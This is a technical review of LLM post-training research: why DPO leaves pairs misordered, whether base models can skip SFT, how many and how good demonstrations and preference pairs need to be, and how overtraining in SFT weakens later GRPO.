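Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, explain why DPO leaves so many pairs in the wrong order. The size of each update depends on how much the model has improved on its reference, not on whether it now favours the chosen answer. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 50 lower than for the rejected one, and training has reduced the gap to 10. The model still gives the rejected answer about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. But because the gap has shrunk by 40, the weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018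 (with beta at 0.1), and the pair has almost no further effect on training. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

To estimate how often the problem could arise, one study measured how often three versions of Llama 3 8B gave the rejected answer in an UltraFeedback pair a higher total probability than the preferred one. The three were the base model, an SFT model, and a model that had gone through both SFT and preference tuning. The rate fell with each stage of training but was still about 45% for the third model. Length may explain part of this, because a longer answer usually has a lower total probability.

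Their method, HyPO, changes one term of the DPO loss. Where the reference model favours the rejected answer, HyPO treats the reference as neutral, so the update stays large until the trained model favours the chosen answer. Starting from the same SFT model, HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and raised the AlpacaEval score from 24.3 to 28.8. HyPO removes one disadvantage of a poor reference, but the loss terms for an opening shared by both answers would still cancel. Yuan and colleagues gave their base models an SFT stage with about 200,000 demonstrations, so the results don't show whether HyPO could do without one.

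A developer could also use a stronger model as the reference, but Liu and colleagues found that this helps only if the two models are compatible. Using Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as the reference raised their Mistral model's best score from 16.3 to 20.3, while using Llama 3 70B Instruct, a much stronger model, lowered it to 15.4. For Tülu 2, which is built on Llama 2, the Llama reference raised the best score from 10.5 to 11.2 and the Mistral reference lowered it to 7.9. These models had also all been through SFT.

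### Can a strong base model skip SFT?

The best evidence that models can skip the supervised stage (SFT) comes from KTO. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the original Llama models on three public sets of human feedback, with and without SFT first. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the answers used as SFT targets. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone did about as well as SFT followed by KTO. Every other method they tested did worse without SFT. DPO alone produced much longer answers and sometimes invented whole conversations, while KTO alone kept answers about the same length.

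KTO uses a separate label for each answer, so it can raise the probability of a good answer without a bad one to compare it with. This should make it easier to learn a new format from good answers. But if good and bad answers are equally common and open the same way, KTO's upward and downward pushes on that opening also cancel at the start of training. That may be why KTO had a cold-start problem in Raghavendra and colleagues' maths experiment, where the answers shared much of their format.

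Ethayarajh and colleagues also report results for Llama 3 8B, a newer base model, trained on UltraFeedback:

| Training | AlpacaEval | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then KTO | 10.6 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| KTO alone | 11.3 | 65.3 | 57.9 |

Skipping SFT made almost no difference on the first two tests and lowered the maths score by 2.3 points, a drop small enough to be chance. The apparent conflict with the cold-start result may come from the different maths prompts. Ethayarajh and colleagues included eight worked examples, which showed the model how to lay out a solution, while Raghavendra and colleagues gave only instructions. Both results make sense if a base model can already do much of the maths and mainly needs to be shown the form of an answer, through demonstrations in training or examples in the prompt.

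Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards can also start from a base model, because it doesn't depend on answers that another model wrote and the base model would be unlikely to produce. Raghavendra and colleagues note that DeepSeek's developers improved a base model's reasoning this way without SFT. Lowering an answer's probability can still do damage, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO and provides a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update. SFT may also remain worthwhile, since GRPO did much better in Fesser and colleagues' protein experiment with a supervised share of 20% than on its own.

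Recent base models might need less SFT if their pretraining data already contains many questions with answers and worked solutions. Training on such text would make a model more likely to produce a worked solution before any post-training, which should weaken both causes of the cold-start problem. The results for Llama 3 8B are consistent with this, since the original Llama models could skip SFT only at 13 billion parameters or more. But Llama 3 differs from the original models in many other ways, and the two sets of results used different data and tests.

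None of these experiments varied only the pretraining data. A proper test would pretrain two models that differ only in how much instruction-like text they see, then train copies of each with 1,000, 100 and no demonstrations. More instruction-like text would probably help most with common answer formats, such as numbered solutions. A company's own report template would still be unfamiliar to the base model, so a few demonstrations would remain the most direct way to teach it.

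## How small can the supervised set be, and how much does quality matter?

The cold-start runs used a fixed total number of examples, so they can't show how many demonstrations a developer needs when they already have plenty of comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this by keeping the comparisons the same and varying only the number of demonstrations.

### Cutting the demonstrations

They fine-tuned seven copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, for one pass each, on different fractions of UltraChat, a public set of conversations generated by ChatGPT. They then applied eight preference-tuning methods to every copy and to the base model, using all 61,135 training pairs in UltraFeedback. They scored the resulting models by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

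| Part of UltraChat | Demonstrations | SFT updates (batches of 128) | Demonstrations as a share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,079 | 16 | 3% |
| 3% | 6,236 | 49 | 9% |
| 5% | 10,393 | 81 | 15% |
| 10% | 20,787 | 162 | 25% |
| 25% | 51,966 | 406 | 46% |
| 50% | 103,933 | 812 | 63% |
| 100% | 207,865 | 1,624 | 77% |

Even 5% of the demonstrations gave much better results than starting from the base model, and scores had mostly leveled off by 10%. With 5% to 10%, most methods reached at least 95% of their score with the full set.

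The methods differed more when demonstrations were scarce. DPO is a pairwise method, which learns from the gap between two answers. Pointwise methods instead raise the good answer's score and lower the bad answer's score separately. With 1% to 5% of UltraChat, DPO and the similar method IPO did best. Two other pairwise methods, SimPO and ORPO, have no reference model, and at 3% they fell behind even ASFT, a pointwise method that was among the weakest with the full set. Above 5%, the pairwise methods generally led. DPO therefore looks like a sensible choice for a developer with few demonstrations, although its lead over other methods at 1% doesn't mean it does as well as it would with the full set.

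IPO scored 28.2 with all of UltraChat, so 95% of that score is 26.8, which is close to no loss. The standard error on such a score is about 0.8, so a difference of 1.4 points is hard to tell from chance. SFT on all of UltraChat, with no preference tuning, scored only 10.3, so most of the final score came from the preference pairs. The extra 187,000 demonstrations added little.

At the 10% mark there are about three pairs per demonstration, the ratio that Raghavendra and colleagues suggest. But 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations is 10 to 20 times the 1,000 that made a large difference in the cold-start runs. The smaller sets may have done worse partly because they also got less training. One pass over 2,079 conversations is only 16 updates, and a developer with so few would normally make several passes. The researchers also reused the preference-tuning settings that had worked best after full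 SFT, which may have further hurt the results for the smaller sets.

The best beta for DPO was 0.003, about a thirtieth of the usual 0.1. A beta this low lets the model move far from its SFT starting point, so the demonstrations might matter more with a higher beta. AlpacaEval consists of general requests, so the plateau is weak evidence about maths, where more demonstrations keep helping for longer.

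### LIMA and the 1,000 examples

In *LIMA*, the best-known case for a tiny supervised set, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference stage. They used a small set to test their superficial alignment hypothesis.

The LIMA team wanted the prompts to vary but the answers to share a consistent style. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 examples from an academic collection of language tasks, and wrote the remaining 200 examples themselves. A Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer to its question, score at least 10 and be between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long. They excluded answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers.

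Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. In 43% of cases they rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's, and in 65% at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also usually beat a model of the same size trained on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 demonstrations. The Alpaca comparison is fairer because both models started from the same base. DaVinci003 had a different base model, so LIMA's result against it can't show that 1,000 demonstrations are worth more than a preference stage.

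A small set also leaves gaps. LIMA's had no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. Adding 30 dialogues cut this to 1 of 46, so a few examples were enough to fix the gap once someone had noticed it. Only 13 of the demonstrations dealt with harmful requests, and the model responded safely to 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

### How DEITA selects demonstrations

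Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such careful curation is hard to scale up. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) automated it. Their method, DEITA, chooses a few thousand demonstrations from a pool of about 300,000 by looking for difficult instructions, good answers and variety.

To measure difficulty, they took 2,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite each one five times, making it harder each time. ChatGPT then scored all six versions side by side, because it tended to give nearly every instruction the same score when it saw them one at a time. They trained a small LLaMA model to predict these scores so that it could rate the whole pool cheaply. They built a scorer for answer quality in the same way.

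DEITA multiplies each example's difficulty and quality scores and sorts the pool by the product. With invented scores, an instruction with a difficulty of 4 and an answer with a quality of 5 would get 20, while a harder instruction (6) with a poor answer (2) would get only 12. DEITA then works down the list, adding each example unless it is too similar to one already in the set, until the set is full.

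With 6,000 demonstrations chosen this way, Mistral 7B scored 7.22 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. With 10,000 chosen at random it scored 5.89. DPO on 10,000 random UltraFeedback pairs then raised the DEITA model from 7.22 to 7.55. Zephyr, built on the same base model with about 200,000 demonstrations and 60,000 pairs, makes an interesting comparison:

| Test | DEITA, SFT only | Zephyr, SFT only | DEITA, after DPO | Zephyr, after DPO |
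|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.22 | 5.32 | 7.55 | 7.34 |
| AlpacaEval | 80.8 | 75.1 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (knowledge and reasoning) | 64.9 | 60.9 | 69.9 | 66.4 |

After SFT, the DEITA model led Zephyr by 1.9 points on MT-Bench. After DPO, it led by 0.2 and its lead on AlpacaEval had disappeared, but most of its lead on the knowledge and reasoning tests remained. This suggests that preference tuning can make up for mediocre demonstrations in chat, but does less to close a gap in knowledge or reasoning. The comparison is far from controlled, though, because Zephyr had six times as many preference pairs, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the public Zephyr SFT model was not the best one its developers had.

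DEITA also reports a less favourable result for the 1,000 LIMA examples. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 4.29 on MT-Bench after training on them, compared with 5.84 after training on 6,000 random examples from DEITA's pool. MT-Bench includes second turns, maths and coding, and LIMA's set contains little of these.

### Selection and volume since 2025

More recent work on large public datasets finds smaller gains from selection. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate every example in the Tülu 3 and SmolTalk demonstration sets, then combined the best of both into a new set called TuluTalk. They tried the recipe on samples of about a tenth of the data before using it on everything. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

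| Demonstrations | Average of 14 tests | Instruction following | GSM8K | Coding (HumanEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 sample, 100,000 | 48.1 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 50.6 | 63.3 |
| TuluTalk trial, 83,000 | 48.6 | 63.9 | 69.5 | 51.2 | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3 in full, 940,000 | 50.3 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 58.5 | 62.9 |
| TuluTalk in full, 808,000 | 51.6 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 63.9 |

Selection added 0.5 points to the average for the small sets and 1.3 for the large ones. Roughly ten times as much data added two to three points. Nearly all of that gain came from skills such as instruction following, maths and coding, while knowledge scores barely changed. This fits the earlier finding that models learn format quickly and reasoning slowly, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that 1,000 demonstrations are enough for everything.

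Their first attempt at selection kept only examples with excellent prompts and high-scoring answers, about 80,000 in all. The resulting Llama model was worse at instruction following and coding than one trained on the unfiltered Tülu 3 sample. The strict filter had removed many requests for information, which made up 12% of the selected set, compared with 25% of Tülu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk. Filtering for quality also changes the mix of topics, because some kinds of request are harder to answer impressively. Adding 3,000 examples from the neglected categories, at a slightly lower standard, restored Llama's coding score but not its instruction following.

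Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) get much larger gains with *Data-DPO*, a method for selecting demonstrations, on models that handle images as well as text. They argue that an example's value depends on the model that will learn from it. They take a single training step on a small batch and record how much the loss falls on each example. They then use these differences to train a scorer that predicts which of two examples the model would learn more from. The scorer's loss is modelled on DPO, but the method involves no preference tuning of the model itself. The final selection also takes quality and variety into account.

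On Vision-Flan, a general instruction dataset, training on 5% of the data chosen this way gave 100.8% of the full-data score on average, while a random 5% gave 93.0%. At 10%, the figures were 102.6% and 95.3%. Random subsets therefore kept most of the performance, as with UltraChat, and good selection made up the difference. Sun and colleagues also found that taking these measurements on a model already trained on 5% of the data made the selection worse, which suggests that a developer can't simply reuse a set selected for a different model.

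All of these methods except LIMA's hand-written part start from a large pool of existing demonstrations, which makes them less useful to a developer who has to pay for new annotations. Choosing the best 6,000 of 300,000 demonstrations saves a lot of training time, but commissioning the full pool at a dollar each would cost $300,000 before any selection. For new human data, the money is better spent on better writers, clearer guidelines and a planned spread of topics. Selection is most useful when candidates are nearly free, such as answers from a cheap model.

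### Separating quality from quantity

A fair test of how much quality matters would use the same prompts with two sets of answers, similar in length but different in quality. For each set, it would train one model on, say, 1,000 examples and another on 10,000, with the same number of updates for all four models. Each model would then go through the same preference stage, with settings tuned separately, and researchers would compare scores before and after that stage.

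None of these studies does all of this. Zhou and colleagues came close for SFT. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on either 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers or 2,000 unfiltered ones, and had ChatGPT grade the results on a six-point scale. The model trained on the filtered answers scored 0.5 points higher. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data made no clear difference. But the filters also changed the length and style of the answers, so the comparison with unfiltered data didn't test quality alone.

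Length turns out to be a serious complication. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried out simple rules for choosing 6,000 demonstrations, with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and two pools, one of them full of weak examples. The MT-Bench scores were:

| Rule for choosing | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Most difficult instructions | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Best answers | 6.19 | 5.67 |
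| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |

In the weaker pool, picking the longest answers worked as well as picking the ones the quality scorer rated highest. Either length was a good sign of quality there, or GPT-4 gave higher grades to models that had learned to write more. In the stronger pool, the quality scorer worked better than length. Careful selection made about twice as much difference in the weaker pool, as one would expect if it helps mainly by removing bad examples.

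The evidence doesn't show how much the quality of demonstrations matters when preference tuning follows. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations but not their quality. The DEITA experiment applied DPO only to a model trained on its selected set, not to one trained on a random set of the same size. That extra run would have taken little compute, and it would show whether the advantage of good demonstrations survives preference tuning. The comparison with Zephyr suggests that much of the advantage would fade in chat. If so, money spent on polishing chat demonstrations would be better spent on preference pairs, and careful selection would matter most for maths, code and other skills that models learn less well from pairs.

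### Quality in the preference pairs

The same trade-off applies to the larger dataset, where each pair contains a chosen answer and a rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find that the quality of the chosen answer matters far more. Performance changed little when they kept the chosen answers fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones. Improving the chosen answers helped consistently, even when the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed the same.

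They support this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss, which assumes that the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{DPO}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here π_w is an answer's probability among the chosen answers, and π_l is its probability among the rejected ones. If beta is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, everything but π_w cancels. DPO then has the same target as SFT on the chosen answers, so the quality of those answers limits how good the trained model can be.

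That seems to contradict Geng and colleagues, whose models improved by learning from chosen answers no better than their own. The exponent may explain part of the difference. Suppose the reference model writes concise answers half the time, and concise answers make up 60% of the chosen set and 40% of the rejected set. With beta at 1, the best model by this formula writes concisely 69% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the ratio of 1.5 is raised to the tenth power, giving about 58, and the model writes concisely almost always. A low beta can therefore make whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected answers much more common in the model's answers than in the chosen ones. This helps if the difference is better quality and hurts if it is more headings. The two studies' results still conflict on whether improving the chosen answers keeps helping once they are better than the model's own.

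*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a quality audit of public preference data. It used an independent reward model to score both answers in every pair of five datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 preference data, the scores matched the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong, because reward models make mistakes too and many pairs contain two nearly identical answers. But a pair that two reasonable judges rank differently is probably of little use for training.

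They then built a cleaner mixture from all five. Their first version kept pairs with good prompts, labels that matched the reward model's scores, and chosen answers that scored reasonably highly. Trained on these 170,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.2, barely above the 54.0 it reached with the much larger Tülu 3 set, and it was worse at coding and instruction following. As with the demonstrations, strict filtering had cut the share of requests for information, this time from 49% to 29%. Adding 17,000 maths and coding pairs raised the average to 55.4, and adding 3,000 more pairs for information and reasoning, some with prompts of only average quality, raised it to 56.0.

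The final set, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 set, but all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues tested scored higher when trained on it, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Some of that gain may come from drawing on five sources rather than from cleaner labels. The researchers found that filtering by prompt quality, reward or task alone wasn't enough.

Removing doubtful labels is compatible with favouring hard pairs, since a useful pair has a real difference in quality that the model hasn't yet learned to recognise. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs by how hard they are for a model to order, measured by the gap between the answers' implied rewards, and often matches the results of training on the full set with far fewer pairs.

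If a model learns nothing from a quarter of the preference pairs a developer buys, each useful pair effectively costs a third more than its purchase price. This hardly matters at GPT-4o's price of $0.0011 per label. At $0.67 per human comparison, though, each useful pair costs about $0.89, and it may be worth paying a second annotator to check the close calls.

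## Can too much supervised training weaken the second stage?

A developer can lengthen the supervised stage by buying more demonstrations or by making more passes over the existing ones. Ten passes over 1,000 demonstrations take as many updates as one pass over 10,000, but the model trains on only a tenth as many different answers. Extra passes require no new annotation, so they are tempting when the supervised set is small. However, they may raise the model's score after SFT and still leave it worse after the second stage.

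### More passes before preference tuning

In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tried training the chat model Zephyr for one to three epochs (full passes over the data) in each stage. If the SFT model had trained for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made it worse. Their final recipe was one epoch of SFT and then three of DPO.

Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, found the opposite in a much narrower task. They trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Each test item pairs code that has a known flaw with its repaired version, and the model gets credit only if it finds the flaw in the first and recognises that it is gone from the second. Starting DPO after five epochs of SFT instead of one raised this score by 34.9%. The same change raised ORPO's score by only 14.5%, probably because ORPO's loss already contains an SFT term, so it depends less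 on the earlier SFT.

These are relative gains on low scores. The final DPO model got 16.9% of the items right and the final ORPO model 15.1%. If both started from five epochs of SFT, the one-epoch versions must have scored about 12.6% and 13.2%. SFT alone reached 15.0%, higher than either one-epoch version, so one epoch of SFT probably left much of the task unlearned.

Epochs are also a poor unit for comparing the two studies because their datasets differ in size. The vulnerability dataset has 15,594 training prompts, and the researchers dropped those that the teacher model never answered correctly. With one answer per prompt, five epochs come to at most 78,000 examples, less than half of the roughly 200,000 that Zephyr was trained on in one epoch.

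The source of the pairs may matter too. Zephyr's pairs came from other models, and an SFT model that strongly favors its own style may assign such answers very low probability. DPO then lowers the probability of rejected answers that are already improbable, which is when the squeezing effect is strongest. Li and colleagues instead had the SFT model write eight answers to each prompt and paired correct ones with incorrect ones.

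Extra SFT can also help with that method. A prompt yields a pair only if the eight answers include at least one success and one failure. If the model is right 5% of the time, about 34% of prompts will qualify, and if it is right 15% of the time, about 73% will. On a task this hard, a better SFT model could supply twice as many pairs. In ordinary chat, where nearly any two answers can be ranked, this advantage would mostly disappear.

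Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so any explanation for their conflicting results is a guess. The results do show that one epoch of supervised training is not always enough before DPO.

### When the second stage has no preference pairs

Most research on overtraining concerns reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, which uses no preference pairs. Its results are only indirect evidence about training on a small supervised dataset and then on preference pairs.

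The vulnerability study allows a direct comparison of DPO and GRPO because it ran both from the same series of SFT models, trained from one base model on the same demonstrations. GRPO did much worse with no SFT than with some. But starting GRPO after five epochs of SFT instead of three lowered the final score by 9.1%, even though the five-epoch model was better before GRPO began. The extra epochs helped DPO.

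Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found similar reversals in mathematics after training hundreds of models. When they trained Mistral NeMo 12B repeatedly on the same demonstrations, its score after SFT kept improving for up to four epochs, but its score after GRPO stopped improving after two. The reversal was more extreme for the Qwen3-4B base model. SFT raised its score substantially, yet even after GRPO, several of the resulting models scored well below a copy trained with GRPO alone.

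Some repetition still helped. For the same number of SFT updates, two epochs on half the demonstrations usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after GRPO. With heavier repetition, a higher score after SFT did not always mean a higher score after GRPO. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model trained on varied, unrepeated demonstrations scored 5% lower after SFT than one trained on repeated data, but 5.9% higher after GRPO. Some of the runs with repeated data also used a higher learning rate, so repetition may not be the only cause.

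Easy demonstrations had a similar effect. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved quickly during SFT but then gained less from GRPO than models trained on a random sample. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, which makes them easy to imitate but less useful for learning harder reasoning.

### More demonstrations leave more room

The picture changes when a longer supervised stage means new demonstrations. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 different solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They saved the model at various points and ran reinforcement learning from each. To estimate how far each run could go, they fitted an S-shaped curve to its scores and extended it to unlimited computing.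 The room left for improvement, which they call plasticity, is

$$PL = A_{post} - P_{SFT}$$

where *P*<sub>SFT</sub> is the score after SFT and *A*<sub>post</sub> is the estimated ceiling. With the full dataset, an early switch to reinforcement learning gave a ceiling of 80.7. Ten times as much SFT raised it to 84.0, with a score of 77.3 before reinforcement learning and so 6.7 points of room.

Ding and colleagues divide SFT into phases by the loss on held-out demonstrations. The best time to switch to the second stage was usually while that loss was within 2% of its minimum. On one set of 102,000 easy problems, the best time was slightly later, after the loss had started to rise. Once the loss was 10% or more above its minimum, the performance ceiling on that set fell sharply.

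The run that did this damage used less than half as much computing as the best run on 889,000 solutions, but about four times as much per demonstration. This suggests that the harm came from repetition rather than the total amount of training.

The ceilings are extrapolations, so the scores that models actually reached are a useful check. Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, switching to reinforcement learning when the held-out loss was lowest:

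| Demonstrations | Score after SFT | Best score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 102,000, easy problems | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| 102,000, hard problems | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| 889,000 | 67.7 | 70.4 |

The largest set gave the best starting score and the largest gain. But most of the difference in the final scores was already there after SFT, and even the largest gain was under three points. The demonstrations are also long worked solutions from a much stronger model. These results are a reason not to rely on 1,000 demonstrations to teach a weak model difficult mathematics, but they are weak evidence about how many a chat model needs before training on comparisons.

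### Two epochs against thirty-two

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of repetition alone in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They trained EvoLM-4B, a base model whose pretraining data excluded the test problems, on the same maths demonstrations for either 2 or 32 epochs, then ran GRPO on both versions. They held the learning rate constant, so the two versions differed only in the number of epochs.

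| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training demonstrations | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Average score after SFT | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average score after GRPO | 17.0 | 14.9 |

The 32-epoch model looked like the better choice after SFT, but it then gained 4.9 points from GRPO, while the other model gained 7.9. Few developers would make 32 passes at a constant learning rate, so the effect is probably larger here than in normal practice.

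A second experiment, on customer-service tasks with Qwen3-8B, had less consistent results. After reinforcement learning, the overtrained model succeeded on 70.3% of retail tasks, compared with 78.3% for the moderately trained one. On airline tasks, the overtrained model did better, succeeding on 19.9% compared with 16.1%.

### Results that are harder to read

*SPEAR* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of training problems used for SFT in steps of ten percentage points, training Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. SFT used a stronger model's solutions, and GRPO on the remaining problems rewarded correct answers and steps that matched the stronger model's. Performance was best with 30% of the problems used for SFT and declined gradually above that.

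SPEAR attributes the decline to lost exploration, but a larger supervised share also left fewer problems for GRPO, only 1,500 when SFT took 80%. Any fixed budget has this trade-off, including the one in the GRPO sweep by Wang and colleagues. SPEAR's SFT stage also made five passes over its problems, while GRPO made only one. The result is a reasonable guide to dividing a dataset, but it can't show that SFT itself caused the decline.

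Sometimes the demonstrations don't suit the model. In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) wanted to train Qwen2.5-VL, which can already answer questions about video, to reason before answering when necessary. In early experiments, SFT on a public set of written reasoning about videos made the model worse. They dropped SFT and ran reinforcement learning directly on 83,000 examples. They describe large collections of such reasoning as expensive and often noisy. Long explanations are also little help with the many video questions that depend on seeing the right thing.

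In that case, the number of passes may not have been the problem. Training on mediocre demonstrations can make a model that already works worse, but a base model that can't yet answer in the right form can learn much more from them.

### Why an overtrained model gains less

GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, so a prompt provides no learning signal when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

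Suppose one model always solves 40 of 100 problems and never solves the rest. Another can solve 80 of them, but each only 45% of the time. The first model has the higher average accuracy, 40% against 36%. But its 16 answers to any given problem will be all right or all wrong, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them. The second model will almost always produce a mix of right and wrong answers on each of its 80 problems, and reinforcement learning can make it solve them reliably.

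Extra passes over the supervised data make a model's answers more consistent. The SFT loss keeps falling as the probability of each demonstrated token approaches one, which leaves less probability for the alternatives. EvoLM-4B's entropy was 0.184 after moderate training and 0.024 after overtraining. With natural logarithms, the first figure is the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5%, and the second corresponds to about 99.6% and 0.4%. If every token in a 100-token answer were like this, the moderately trained model would write its single most likely answer about 1% of the time, and the overtrained one about 67% of the time. Real entropy varies from token to token, but sampling 16 answers from the overtrained model would still produce many near-copies.

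Liu and colleagues also found that after 32 epochs of SFT, a small number of weights had moved very far from their values in the base model. The later reinforcement learning moved these weights much less than SFT had. During GRPO, the overtrained model had larger gradients than the other model, yet its weights changed less, possibly because successive gradients pointed in conflicting directions and largely cancelled out.

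They tested this account by trying to reverse the damage. They averaged each weight of the overtrained model with its value in the base model, which halves every change that SFT made. GRPO from the averaged model reached 17.0, the same score as from the two-epoch model. They then reset the neurons most responsible for the overconfident predictions to their base values. The resulting model had the lowest score of the starting points, 5.4, but GRPO raised it to 17.5, the highest final score.

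The recovery is good evidence that overtraining caused the lost gains. It doesn't show whether the weight changes or the lost diversity were responsible, because averaging with the base model reduces the weight changes and also restores diversity.

### A theory in which longer SFT helps

Patel and colleagues' simplified theory, introduced in the discussion of computing budgets, predicts the opposite of these results. In their classifier, longer SFT lowers the error that reinforcement learning eventually reaches, with diminishing returns. They also trained a real language model, OLMo 2 1B, on grade-school maths. Its rewards rose quickly after some SFT but stayed near zero for a while without it.

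The theory leaves out the conditions that cause overtraining. The classifier gets fresh examples at every step, so it can't memorise a small set through repetition. It is also a single-layer network that always gives the same decision for the same input, so it has no diversity of answers to lose. Longer SFT in this model is like collecting more demonstrations, and the theory is consistent with Ding and colleagues on that point. This is a good reason not to cut SFT short when data are plentiful, but it doesn't justify a tenth pass over 1,000 examples.

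### Stopping earlier or changing the loss

The simplest remedy is to stop SFT sooner, but accuracy after SFT is a poor guide to when to stop. Among the Llama 3 models that Kang and colleagues trained, that accuracy explained only 43% of the variation in scores after GRPO.

Kang and colleagues found two measures that predict the final score better than ordinary accuracy does. One is the loss on held-out demonstrations, which rises as the model begins to memorise. The other is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. In the example above, the consistent model would have a Pass@64 of 40% and the varied one almost 80%, which matches their potential. When they varied the number of examples and epochs, the rank correlation with the final score on Llama 3 was 0.75 for ordinary accuracy and 0.95 for Pass@64. On Mistral NeMo, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.92. Held-out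 loss did about as well as Pass@64, but it can't be used to compare models trained on different datasets, because some datasets are easier to predict.

*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping SFT early to preserve the model's diversity. The best stopping point depends on how diversity is measured. In the EvoLM-4B runs, entropy fell from 0.281 in an undertrained model to 0.184 after two epochs and 0.024 after 32, so a developer who stopped at the highest entropy would stop almost immediately. The gap between the chance of success in several attempts and in one attempt was more informative. It rose from 13.7 points to 15.3 at two epochs, then fell to 11.2, so a developer could stop when it begins to shrink. Liu and colleagues caution that early stopping works only if the developer can reliably identify the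 right moment.

Another remedy is to reweight each token's SFT loss. The gradient of −log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*, so a demonstrated token with a probability of 1% gets a factor of 100, and one with a probability of 50% gets a factor of 2. The least probable tokens can therefore dominate an update. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for it, which cancels the 1/*p* factor. PEAR (2026, unrelated to SPEAR) also reweights the SFT loss to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, using importance weights that reduce the influence of text the model would be unlikely to write itself.

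Reweighting can weaken useful training signal, because the surprising tokens it downweights are sometimes what the demonstrations are meant to teach. In the EvoLM-4B experiment, DFT followed by GRPO scored 15.2, barely above the overtrained model's 14.9 and well below the 17.0 achieved with two epochs of ordinary SFT. This is only one test of one method, but it suggests trying fewer epochs before changing the loss.

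### Which lessons apply to preference data?

The shortage of varied answers should matter less for DPO on a fixed dataset. Each pair contains a better and a worse answer whether or not the model would write either of them, so DPO always has a contrast to learn from. This may be why five epochs of SFT hurt GRPO in the vulnerability study while DPO kept improving. Diversity matters again if the SFT model writes the pairs, because the model learns little from comparing two nearly identical answers.

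Overconfidence can also harm DPO. A model that puts almost all its probability on one next token assigns very low probabilities to answers in any other style, and it is hard for DPO to make those answers likely when the same model is its reference. This reasoning fits Zephyr's results, but the reinforcement learning studies didn't test it, and Kang and colleagues list DPO among the questions for future work.

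The advice to prefer new demonstrations to many repeats probably also applies before preference training, because it is based on memorisation during SFT rather than on the second stage. Held-out loss is easy to measure before either kind of second stage, but it isn't enough on its own, since InstructGPT's human ratings kept improving long after that loss had started to rise. Pass@64 is harder to use for open-ended requests because there is no checker to decide which of the 64 answers is correct.

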